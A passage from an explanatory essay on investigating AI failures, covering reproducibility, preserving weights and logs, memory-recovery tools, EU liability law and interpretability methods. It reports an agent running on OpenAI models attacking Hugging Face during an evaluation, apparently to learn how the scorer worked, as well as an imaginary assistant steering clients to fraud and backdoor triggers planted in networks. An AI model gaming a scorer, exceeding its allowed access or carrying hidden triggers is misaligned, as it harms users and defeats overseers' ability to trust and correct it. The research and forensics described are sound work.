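Human feedback is harder still to reproduce. A rater may score the same answer differently the second time, or may have left the company before the rerun. If the rerun produces different answers, the original ratings won't cover them. Developers can reuse a fixed collection of ratings, but they can't recreate users' reactions to each new version of a product such as Cursor's Composer. A complete log of those reactions would let the company repeat the original updates, but it would not show how the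 same users would have reacted to a different model.

### How often a recipe fails and why one system failed

Reruns can be informative even when they do not re-create the failed system. Suppose the manufacturer repeats the factory training 50 times with different seeds and tests each network on the accident recording. If four of them fail to brake, the best estimate is that the training recipe produces this failure about 8% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 19%.

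This figure helps in judging whether a repair worked. If the manufacturer changes the recipe and trains ten new networks, all ten may brake even if the change did nothing. The probability of that at the old rate is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, so ten successes are weak evidence of a repair. Fifty successes in a row would be strong evidence, because their probability at the old rate is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%.

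A manufacturer that could have discovered an 8% failure rate before release may deserve more blame than one whose training recipe almost never fails. The 8% is a share of training runs, not of robots. If the manufacturer trains once and copies the weights to a thousand robots that do not learn in use, either all of them have the fault or none do.

Chang and colleagues found that a model's recipe had much more influence on the rate at which it answered harmful requests than on which ones it answered. The recipe explained about half the variation in that rate, although the interval for this estimate was wide, at 12% to 70%. Estimating a recipe's failure rate takes more than one model. When the team compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong in 23% of cases.

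Retraining a large model enough times may be too expensive. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), researchers trained ten models with about 7 billion weights each, varying only the seed for the starting weights. According to Chang and colleagues, each run took about 15,000 A100-hours, or 78 days on eight of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, so fifty runs would take about 750,000 A100-hours. The developers of the Pythia models decided against training with 25 seeds because it would have cost about 10 million dollars (*Pythia*, 2023). *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, but only up to 410 million weights.

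Rerunning the training does not explain why robot A failed, however many times the manufacturer does it. An 8% failure rate describes the networks that the training process tends to produce, just as a drug's rate of side effects describes its patients as a group without explaining what happened in one patient's body. The four networks that failed to brake could each have failed for a different reason, and without robot A's own weights, investigators cannot tell which of these reasons, if any, applied to it.

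## Preserving the failed system and its records

Robot A does not have to be retrained if someone saved its trained state in time. A copy of the saved file is identical to the original, so the difficulties of repeating a training run do not arise. The argument's fourth premise, that the state is often lost, depends on what developers and operators save and how long they keep it, so it may be true of only some companies.

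### What to keep

To replay robot A's decision, investigators need its weights from that moment, the images and distance readings as they reached the network, and the version of the software that prepared them. If the network carries numbers over from one image to the next, as some do, the replay must also start with the numbers it held at that point. Investigators need the optimiser values only to repeat or continue the learning.

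An assistant built on a language model depends on more things outside its weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an imaginary financial advice firm that uses an assistant from an outside provider. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. To re-create its behaviour, investigators would need:

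- The weights, or at least a reliable record of which version was running.
- The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.
- The retrieval store and any memories as they were at the time. Someone may since have corrected the document that misled the assistant.
- The context that the program assembled from these sources and sent to the model.
- The tool records, which show what the assistant asked other programs to do and what they returned.
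- The sampling settings, which control how the program chooses among the model's possible next tokens.
- The versions of the surrounding software, including the filters that check inputs and outputs.

Investigators also have to show that these items were all part of the system when it failed. If the provider replaces the model without notice, a regulator may test a different model from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links a particular output to the model version, settings, retrieval store and serving conditions that produced it. They describe this capability as missing, and EU law does not yet define such a record.

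### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with the processor and memory and ending with archived disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems:

1. The memory of the GPU or other accelerator, including the network's internal activations. The next request may overwrite it.
2. The assembled context, which usually disappears with the request unless the program logs it.
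3. Network traffic and tool requests in transit.
4. The main memory of the computer that runs the system.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The retrieval store, which changes as people add and remove documents.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its memories.
8. Weights and checkpoints.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer produced the model.

The evidence at the top is available only if somebody set up recording before the incident, and the evidence at the bottom lasts longest but usually stays with the developer. So the people who first notice the harm often have the least access to the evidence that could best explain it.

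This order suits a model with fixed weights. Robot A's weights change as it drives, and Cursor replaces Composer's weights several times a day, so their weights belong much nearer the top. After an accident, the operator should first stop the learning. Switching the robot off does this but also erases the working memory, which may hold the only copy of the latest weights. It is safer to pause the learning program, copy the weights and memory, and only then cut the power.

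### Three investigators of one incident

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access covers the weights, training data and training records. Grey-box access covers the system as the customer runs it, including logs, prompts, retrieval store and tool records, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and whatever else an outsider can observe. These categories are simplified, and a real investigator may have the weights but no logs.

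In the imaginary incident, three parties investigate the same assistant.

| Investigator | Access | What it preserves | What it concludes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | White-box | Weights and the data used for fine-tuning | Someone had planted harmful examples in the fine-tuning data | High |
| Advice firm | Grey-box | Retrieval store, logs and tool records | The suspicious document does not cause the behaviour by itself, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
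| Regulator | Black-box | Transcripts and the reported version number | The assistant steered clients systematically, for an unknown reason | Low |

The regulator later learns that the provider has already updated the model. It tests a surrogate, a model built to imitate the original, but the test cannot show whether the original model or its inputs caused the failure. The firm could examine the inputs and rule out one explanation, but only the provider could look for a cause in the training data.

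The example probably makes the provider's conclusion seem more certain than it is. The provider reaches it by estimating which training examples influenced the behaviour, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such methods are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider also has a stake in the result, since it may have to pay for the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their process a first scaffold, and nobody has yet tested it on a collection of real investigations.

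The warehouse owns robot A, but if it can read only the robot's logs, it has grey-box access. Investigators can get fuller access if the manufacturer gives them the weights or if they can extract the weights themselves.

### Records that developers should keep

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators of AI agents keep three groups of records and make them available on request.

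The first consists of activity logs for every component, including any filters and secondary models. A log should contain the prompts, the outside information the model received, its written reasoning, its answers and its actions, with timestamps and identifiers that link them to a session. If one model writes an answer and another checks it, investigators can use separate logs to find which model failed. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

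The next records to keep are those of the system itself: the exact version, settings such as the random seed, and a change log for each new version. The log should cover new training data, feedback and learning methods, as well as changes to the surrounding code. If the assistant began to steer clients the day after an update, the log would give investigators a short list of possible causes.

Developers should also record what the agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, how the agent obtained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. The agent's own log may not contain all of this. For example, a web-browsing agent's log may consist of screenshots, which do not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

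Complete logs contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include only edited extracts, while investigators of serious cases can see the full record. They also propose secure ways to examine a company's model, such as visits to its premises. They suggest that developers keep records for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing.

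A 30-day default may be too short for a gradual failure. If the financial assistant had steered clients for six weeks before the transaction that exposed it, the first twelve days of logs would have been deleted, along with any record of how the behaviour started. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as financial decisions, even before anything has gone wrong.

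Insurers could also give companies a reason to keep these records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

### Recovering a model from memory

Investigators can sometimes recover the weights even if nobody saved a checkpoint. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for this called AiP, developed mainly at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It works from a memory image, a copy of everything in a running computer's memory at one moment. It needs one image of main memory and, if the network runs on a GPU, another of the GPU's memory.

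The two images complement each other. GPU memory contains the weights as long runs of numbers with no indication of where one layer ends and the next begins. The main memory contains the description of the network. AiP combines them as follows:

1. It finds the running Python program in the main memory and searches the program's list of active objects for one that has the structure of a neural network.
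2. It reads the name, type and dimensions of each layer from this object.
3. It searches for blocks of weights that match these descriptions and discards any that are damaged or no longer in use.
4. It follows the stored memory addresses into the GPU image and copies the weights.
5. It builds an empty network with the same structure on the investigator's computer and fills in the recovered weights.

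Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on five types of network in each of six software versions, three of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch. The networks classified traffic signs, small photographs or film reviews, and the largest had about 95 million weights. AiP recovered all 30 networks, each with the same test accuracy as the original. Recovery took from about one minute to eleven minutes in PyTorch, and up to almost six hours in TensorFlow.

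The team also tested two networks that were still learning. They took ten pairs of memory images of each, five minutes apart. Partway through, they added training images with a hidden trigger, a small mark that makes the network misread a sign. The trigger's success rate rose from almost zero to about 98% in one network and 100% in the other, and remained high after training returned to normal images. At every point, the recovered network matched the running one in accuracy and response to the trigger. The test shows that investigators can recover a usable copy while learning continues, although equal scores would not reveal a few weights copied one step too early or too late. The timing of an image matters because one taken before the team introduced the trigger would have contained a harmless network.

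In another simulation, the team compared two ways of looking for hidden triggers in traffic-sign networks. One method used only the networks' outputs, took about two days per network and found none of the triggers. The other examined the weights that AiP had recovered and found the affected type of sign in every manipulated network, usually in about an hour and a half plus recovery time. It also raised four false alarms. These results concern deliberate manipulation, which may not be the cause of robot A's failure, but they show how much access to the weights can help an investigator.

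AiP requires a complete memory image, but some devices keep their models in protected memory that outsiders cannot copy, and cutting the power erases ordinary memory. AiP also does not recover any custom code that the model needs to run. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone. AiP recovered 9.3 million weights from it, but investigators still could not run the model because some layers used the manufacturer's own code. Their newer tool, ZEN, also recovers the code. It identified the drone's network as a modified version of YOLOv5, a public object-detection model, and added the missing parts to a copy of that model. ZEN matched all 21 models in its tests to the right public original, including a version of the language model Llama 3.

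### Flight recorders and storage

An aircraft's flight recorder saves data before anyone knows there will be an accident. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry a similar device that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal states. If the robot keeps learning, the recorder also needs to save the weights, or enough information to reconstruct them.

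For very large models, this takes a lot of space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, needs

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

for one copy. If the model keeps learning and the developer saves it every hour, the copies take up 24 × 2 = 48 TB a day. This covers only the weights. If the optimiser is Adam and stores its two averages for each weight at 4 bytes each, a copy that can resume learning takes 10 TB, and hourly copies take 240 TB a day.

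The developer can instead save one checkpoint a day and keep an update log, a complete record of the data and random choices used in each training step. An engineer can then repeat the steps from the last checkpoint, as with Open-1B. Suppose the system learns from 5 billion tokens every five hours, or 24 billion a day. If the log needs 16 bytes per token for the token itself, its reward and related values, it takes about 0.4 TB a day. With one full checkpoint, the daily total is 10.4 TB instead of 240 TB.

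A log of the changes to the weights would usually save much less space than a log of the training data, because one training step can change almost every weight. But the data log reproduces the exact weights only if the training is deterministic. Rerunning the training also takes time, and an error in one logged step makes every later state wrong. The developer can detect such errors by saving a hash of the weights every hour, which takes only a few dozen bytes.

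Storage is a much smaller problem for robot A. Suppose its network has 50 million weights and stores each weight and each of its two averages at 4 bytes. A full copy takes 0.6 gigabytes (GB), and hourly copies for 30 days take 432 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. The camera produces far more data, about 1 TB a day at ten colour images a second, each 640 by 640 pixels. Ordinary video compression would reduce this but would also alter the images, so a replay would not start from exactly what the network received. The recorder can instead keep the original images for only the last ten minutes, about 7 GB, and save them permanently when the robot brakes hard or hits something. These images are enough to replay the accident, but not to repeat months of learning.

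### Why a replay can still vary

An exact copy of a model may still give a different answer to the same input. In language models, the main reason is usually sampling. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum covers all possible tokens j. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks a token other than the one with the highest score. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that leads the financial assistant to refuse a transaction and one that leads it to go ahead, and the refusal token scores 2 points higher. The assistant then goes ahead in about 12% of cases at a temperature of 1 and in 1.8% at a temperature of 0.5.

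An investigator who replays the request at the wrong temperature could therefore overestimate the risk more than sixfold. Even at the right temperature, a few harmless replays prove little. If the probability of a harmful response is 1.8%, there is about a 40% chance that 50 replays will all end in a refusal.

The program chooses tokens using pseudorandom numbers, so a replay can repeat its choices if the log contains the seed and the position in the number sequence. If the log contains the assistant's answer, investigators can feed the model the recorded input and answer instead of sampling again. The model then calculates the probability of each token in the answer given everything before it. This reconstructs the internal activity behind the original answer, apart from small rounding differences.

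Rounding can also alter the answer when the program always picks the token with the highest score. A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the GPU adds numbers. If two tokens score 5.0001 and 5.0000, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking. The program then picks a different token, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different. Running the request alone can make the replay repeatable, but its result may still differ from the original, which the server processed alongside other requests.

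Developers can prevent this with batch-invariant operations, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. Changing the number of GPUs that share a model can have the same effect, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents a method for keeping the order of addition the same in that case too. As with deterministic training, developers need to use these methods before the incident.

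If the assistant can carry out real transactions through its tools, a replay could repeat the harm, so investigators should disconnect the tools and supply their recorded responses. This works until the assistant makes a request it did not make the first time, because there is no recorded response to supply.

Robot A is easier to replay. If its network processes one set of sensor readings at a time and chooses its commands without sampling, only rounding can make the replay differ from the original run. Suppose the robot brakes when an output exceeds 0.5. If that output was 0.2 just before the accident, rounding differences of a few millionths could not have changed the decision. If it was 0.4999999, they could have changed it, and the investigators should report that the robot was on the borderline.

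### The duty not to alter the system

The EU's AI Act restricts what a provider may do to a system after a serious incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* page has the current wording, including the amendments that took effect in July 2026. Providers of high-risk AI systems must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for some other cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can submit an incomplete report and add to it later.

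After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. A provider that wanted to retrain robot A to see whether the fault disappeared would therefore have to tell the authorities first.

The rule gives less protection to a system that keeps learning. It covers alterations made as part of an investigation, but does not clearly cover a robot that goes back to work and changes its own weights. It also applies to the provider, while the warehouse operator decides whether the robot drives the next day. It does not require anyone to save a copy. The deadlines are also long compared with how long the evidence lasts. For the trillion-weight model above, keeping every hourly copy of the weights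 for 15 days would take 720 TB of storage.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act appears to apply already, but it may have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems take effect. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where it sets a different date. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date for the reporting duty. But the duty concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply later. According to the National Law Review, the July amendments postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

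The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on the duty by 2 August 2025, but Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft. Once the postponed part of the Act applies, Article 12 will also require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 will require providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These articles should give investigators more logs, but they do not require providers to keep the weights.

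### Who has to prove what

An injured person may also claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. The person hit by robot A could therefore use the directive if the robot reached the market after that date, but the financial assistant's clients could not.

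Normally, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Three parts of the directive make this easier when the product is a learning system.

Article 7 of the directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. Whether this includes learning at a customer's site may depend on how much control the manufacturer keeps over the learning.

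Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the injured person has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, Article 10 requires the court to presume the product was defective. The order covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a manufacturer that routinely overwrote robot A's weights before anyone made a claim might have nothing to disclose and might avoid this presumption.

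Article 10 also covers cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. In these cases, the court must presume a defect or its causal role if the injured person shows that it is likely. One example in the introductory text is a causal link that could be proved only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The injured person does not have to explain how the system's characteristics make the proof difficult.

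A court could therefore award compensation without knowing what happened inside robot A. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the robot's brakes failed because the warehouse had damaged them. To argue that the network worked correctly, the manufacturer would probably need the weights from the time of the accident, so it has a reason to save them.

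## Finding the reason for a failure inside a preserved system

Suppose somebody saved robot A's weights at the moment of the accident, along with the sensor readings that reached the network. Investigators could then repeat the decision, changing one thing each time. The argument's fifth premise is that even this would yield no single reason for the failure.

A very simple version of robot A's network will serve as an example. The robot brakes if its braking output is above 0.5, and that output is

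braking output = P − Q

where P is the activity of a hidden unit that responds to people, and Q is the activity of a unit that responds to pallets. In the accident scene, a pallet stood partly in front of the person. P was 0.8 and Q was 0.6, so the output was 0.2 and the robot drove on. The investigators don't know any of this at the start. They have a large network whose units carry no labels.

### Changing the scene

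The easiest experiment is to edit the recorded images and run the network again. If the investigators brighten the picture, the output stays at 0.2. If they erase the pallet and fill in the rest of the person, the output rises to 0.8 and the robot brakes. Everything else was the same, so they can conclude that the pallet made the difference in this scene. A customer who can only submit inputs could do the same, because the experiment doesn't require looking inside the network.

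A change that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose the scene also contained strong glare, which alone would have been enough to prevent braking. Removing only the pallet or only the glare then changes nothing, but removing both would make the robot brake. Investigators have to test combinations, and ten suspicious details have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Editing can also mislead, because a badly erased pallet may leave a smear that resembles nothing in the training data, and the network may respond to the smear. Investigators can check for this by erasing something irrelevant in the same way.

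These experiments don't show how the pallet affected the decision. It may have hidden so much of the person that no trace of them reached the later layers, or a trace may have reached those layers but something else outweighed it. A better camera position might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

### Reading internal activity with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's internal activity. To find out whether robot A's network held information about the person, investigators could proceed as follows:

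1. Run the network on several thousand recorded images, half of them with a person in view, and save the activity of one layer each time.
2. Train the probe to tell from this activity alone whether the image contained a person. Most probes just compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold.
3. Check the probe on images that played no part in its training.
4. Apply it to the activity from the accident.

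If the probe is accurate on the test images and detects a person in the accident scene, information about the person had very probably reached that layer. If it detects nobody, that is weaker evidence that the information was missing, because the layer may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

Probes were popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to look for features such as sentence length and grammatical categories in the activity of language networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information. For example, if the small example had a third unit that responded perfectly to people but had an output weight of 0, a probe reading that unit would be right every time,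 even though the unit had no influence on the brakes.

### Replacing activity from another scene

To find out what the network used, investigators have to change its activity and observe the output. In activation patching, they copy the new activity from another run:

1. Choose a comparison scene in which the robot braked, as similar as possible to the accident scene.
2. Run the network on it and save the activity of every unit.
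3. Run the network on the accident scene, but overwrite the activity of one unit, or a group of units, with the saved values.
4. Let the later layers continue from there and record the output.
5. Repeat this for other units and groups.

Suppose the comparison scene is the same aisle without the pallet, where P is 0.9 and Q is 0.1. Patching only P into the accident scene gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the robot still drives on. Patching only Q gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it brakes. Together with the probe, this is evidence that the network registered the person but that its response to the pallet outweighed this.

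The result of replacing a unit's activity depends on the replacement values. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small single-author study, tested a language model with 600 million weights on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons (individual hidden units) to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. Zeroing had removed a constant that the model's answer depended on, so the 27% drop isn't evidence that the neurons contained knowledge about the capital in question. A unit whose activity is the same in every scene can't explain why robot A treated one scene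 differently, even if the robot stops working without it.

Patching can also create combinations of activity that no real scene would produce. Some researchers worry that these combinations activate normally dormant pathways, so the patched network reaches its output by a route the original never used.

### Splitting activity into features

Real hidden units are rarely as tidy as P and Q. Many respond to several unrelated things, so a label on a single unit would be misleading. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that investigators train to split a layer's activity into features that are easier to label. It computes

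z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the list of activities in the layer, and z gives the strength of each feature. W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are the autoencoder's own weights, and σ is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero. The output ĥ approximates h using the few features that remain. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖², often with an added penalty for using too many features. To label a feature, investigators look at the inputs on which it is strongest. They can then switch it off and check whether the system's output changes as the label implies.

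The labels depend on which features the autoencoder has learned. Suppose a layer has two units, with activity (3, 4) in the accident scene. One autoencoder has a "person" feature in the direction (1, 0) and a "pallet" feature in the direction (0, 1), so it represents the activity as 3 times "person" plus 4 times "pallet". Another autoencoder also has a "person behind pallet" feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8). It can represent the same activity as 5 times that feature alone, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstruct the activity exactly, so we can't choose between them from the activity alone.

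### A small network with thousands of explanations

Researchers who explain a network's behaviour often take it for granted that there is one correct account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could check very large numbers of candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, for example:

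(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The team wanted to know which steps the network used and where. They deleted parts of the network, ran what was left, and found 85 different sub-networks that still gave the right answer every time. For each sub-network, they looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logical step that fitted its activity. They found about 536 interpretations per sub-network on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

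They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of units whose activity matched each formula's intermediate results. A match counted only if it correctly predicted the output when the team swapped activity between inputs, as in patching. They found valid matches for both formulas, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not settle which one was correct. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of readings, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

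These counts are partly due to the set-up. Two inputs have only four combinations, and many readings can fit four cases. The circuit test also checks only whether a sub-network can do the task by itself, not whether the full network relies on it. Robot A's network has to handle far more varied scenes, which would rule out many candidates, but it also has far more units, which would add new ones. Méloux and colleagues accept that their findings may not carry over to large language models, but argue that someone would then have to show why the problem disappears.

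### How many neurons does it take?

Yavuz looked for the same problem in general-purpose language models built by others, starting with a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. In it, a model had to name the killer of the main character's father in The Lion King. To reach the correct answer, Scar, the model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. After researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked whether removing a smaller group, or a different one, could have produced the same error.

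The study used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights and questions that all needed an intermediate step. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activity from the simpler question about that step, such as who the film's main character is. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one, so Yavuz could test them all. The answer counted as changed if the patch made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar" as its next token.

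| Model | Questions tested | Answer changed with all 12 neurons | Non-overlapping subsets could each change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never changed an answer. It was rarely necessary to use all 12 selected neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

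Some of this variation comes from how close the model already was to changing its answer. Suppose the model's margin in favor of "Scar" is 3 points, and patching any one of four neurons reduces it by 2. Patching any two neurons is then enough to change the answer, so two non-overlapping pairs can each do it. With a margin of 5, it takes three of the four neurons, and any two groups of three must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this finding needs to be tested on new data.

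The study has other limits. It patched activity only at the last token of each question, and it identified the non-overlapping subsets from the scores of two tokens without checking what the model would write. Patching from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. Still, the results suggest that if robot A was on the borderline, many small changes would each have prevented the accident.

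### The tool depends on its seed

A sparse autoencoder is itself a learning system with random starting weights, so two teams that examine the same preserved network can find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network activity in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the overall match as close as possible, and counted two matched features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

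In Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, autoencoders with about 33,000 features shared 42%. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. So a clear label doesn't show that another team would find the same feature. Longer training and an older type of autoencoder increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it.

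Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but that nobody should treat them as a complete list of what the network uses. The network's weights are fixed and only the description changes from one autoencoder to the next, so this doesn't mean the network itself is unstable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* examined the features that fail to reappear. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This higher figure is unsurprising because both the model and the autoencoders were small. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them affected the model's predictions much less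 than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often.

The unstable features pointed in different directions from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of the network's activity, so they were not just noise. Two surveyors can describe the same field with axes that point in different directions. An investigator could therefore report that activity in such a region affected the decision, without relying much on the label of any one feature in it.

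The study measured average effects on ordinary text, but a feature that is rarely active can have a tiny average effect and still determine the outcome in one unusual case. Accident investigators should therefore patch or remove such a feature in the case that failed before they dismiss it.

Some researchers are more optimistic about finding a network's true features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if a network builds its activity from a few features at a time and combines them in enough different ways, no other equally economical set of features describes that activity exactly. Their theory predicts that autoencoders find the most common features first and that larger autoencoders keep them. In two large models that turn texts into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with about 4,000 features also appeared in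 all five larger ones, which had up to 131,072. Peng and colleagues varied the size of the autoencoders and the data, so they did not directly repeat the seed experiments. Their results still suggest that a core of common features is real, but this is less helpful for explaining an accident that depended on an uncommon feature.

Investigators with a preserved network can train several autoencoders, keep the features that recur, and test those features by intervening on them. This takes more computing time but needs no new evidence.

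### Several explanations and one repair

Different explanations of a failure can be compatible. Suppose one team describes robot A's failure in terms of P and Q and reports that the response to the pallet was too strong. Another team uses an autoencoder, finds a single feature S that stands for "person in the clear", where S = P − Q, and reports that S was too weak. If an engineer reduces Q by 0.4, both teams correctly predict an output of 0.6. Their predictions would also match for every other change to P and Q, so the engineer can plan a repair without choosing between the two explanations.

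Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply of this kind, which holds that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. They also point out that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities but give the same predictions. Yavuz's experiment gives the pragmatic view some support. The neurons selected on one wording of a question had very similar effects on other wordings, but much weaker effects on different questions. The explanation therefore predicted new cases, although other subsets of neurons would also have changed the answer.

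Other explanations do conflict, and experiments can often decide between them. Suppose a third team blames poor lighting. If they were right, the robot would brake when the scene is brightened, but it doesn't. It is harder to decide between explanations that predict the same results for every experiment anyone has tried but different results for one that nobody has thought of.

A network can have several ways to fail, which can also affect a repair. In Yavuz's experiment, separate groups of neurons could each change the answer, which would give an engineer more than one way to restore braking. But if two separate groups of units can each stop robot A from braking, the robot will still fail after an engineer finds and disables one of them. The engineer can find out whether the repair worked only by running the repaired network on the accident scene and on many variations of it.

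The fifth premise is therefore right that current methods don't single out one explanation, at least in small networks. But an investigation doesn't need a unique explanation if it can establish which changes would have prevented the failure and rule out explanations that predict the wrong results. A manufacturer could act on the finding that the response to the pallet outweighed the response to the person, and that reducing the response to the pallet restores braking, even if this is one of several correct descriptions.

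### Written reasoning as testimony

Robot A leaves behind only numbers, but many agents built on language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, often called a chain of thought, is the closest thing they have to a statement of their reasons. Like a witness's testimony, it can be accurate, incomplete or false, so investigators should look for evidence that supports or contradicts it.

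Investigators can test a system's stated reason directly if the system has been preserved. Suppose the financial assistant from the previous section wrote that it recommended a product because the client wanted low fees. The investigators delete the client's remark about fees from the recorded input and run the assistant 100 times. If it recommends the product almost as often as before, the remark was not necessary for the recommendation. They can also change the sentence about fees in the written reasoning and let the assistant continue from there. If the recommendation stays the same, that sentence probably had little influence.

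An investigation in 2026 had to rely on written reasoning without such tests. In July, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, about 700 agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was less important to them.

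### The evidence about the agents' motives

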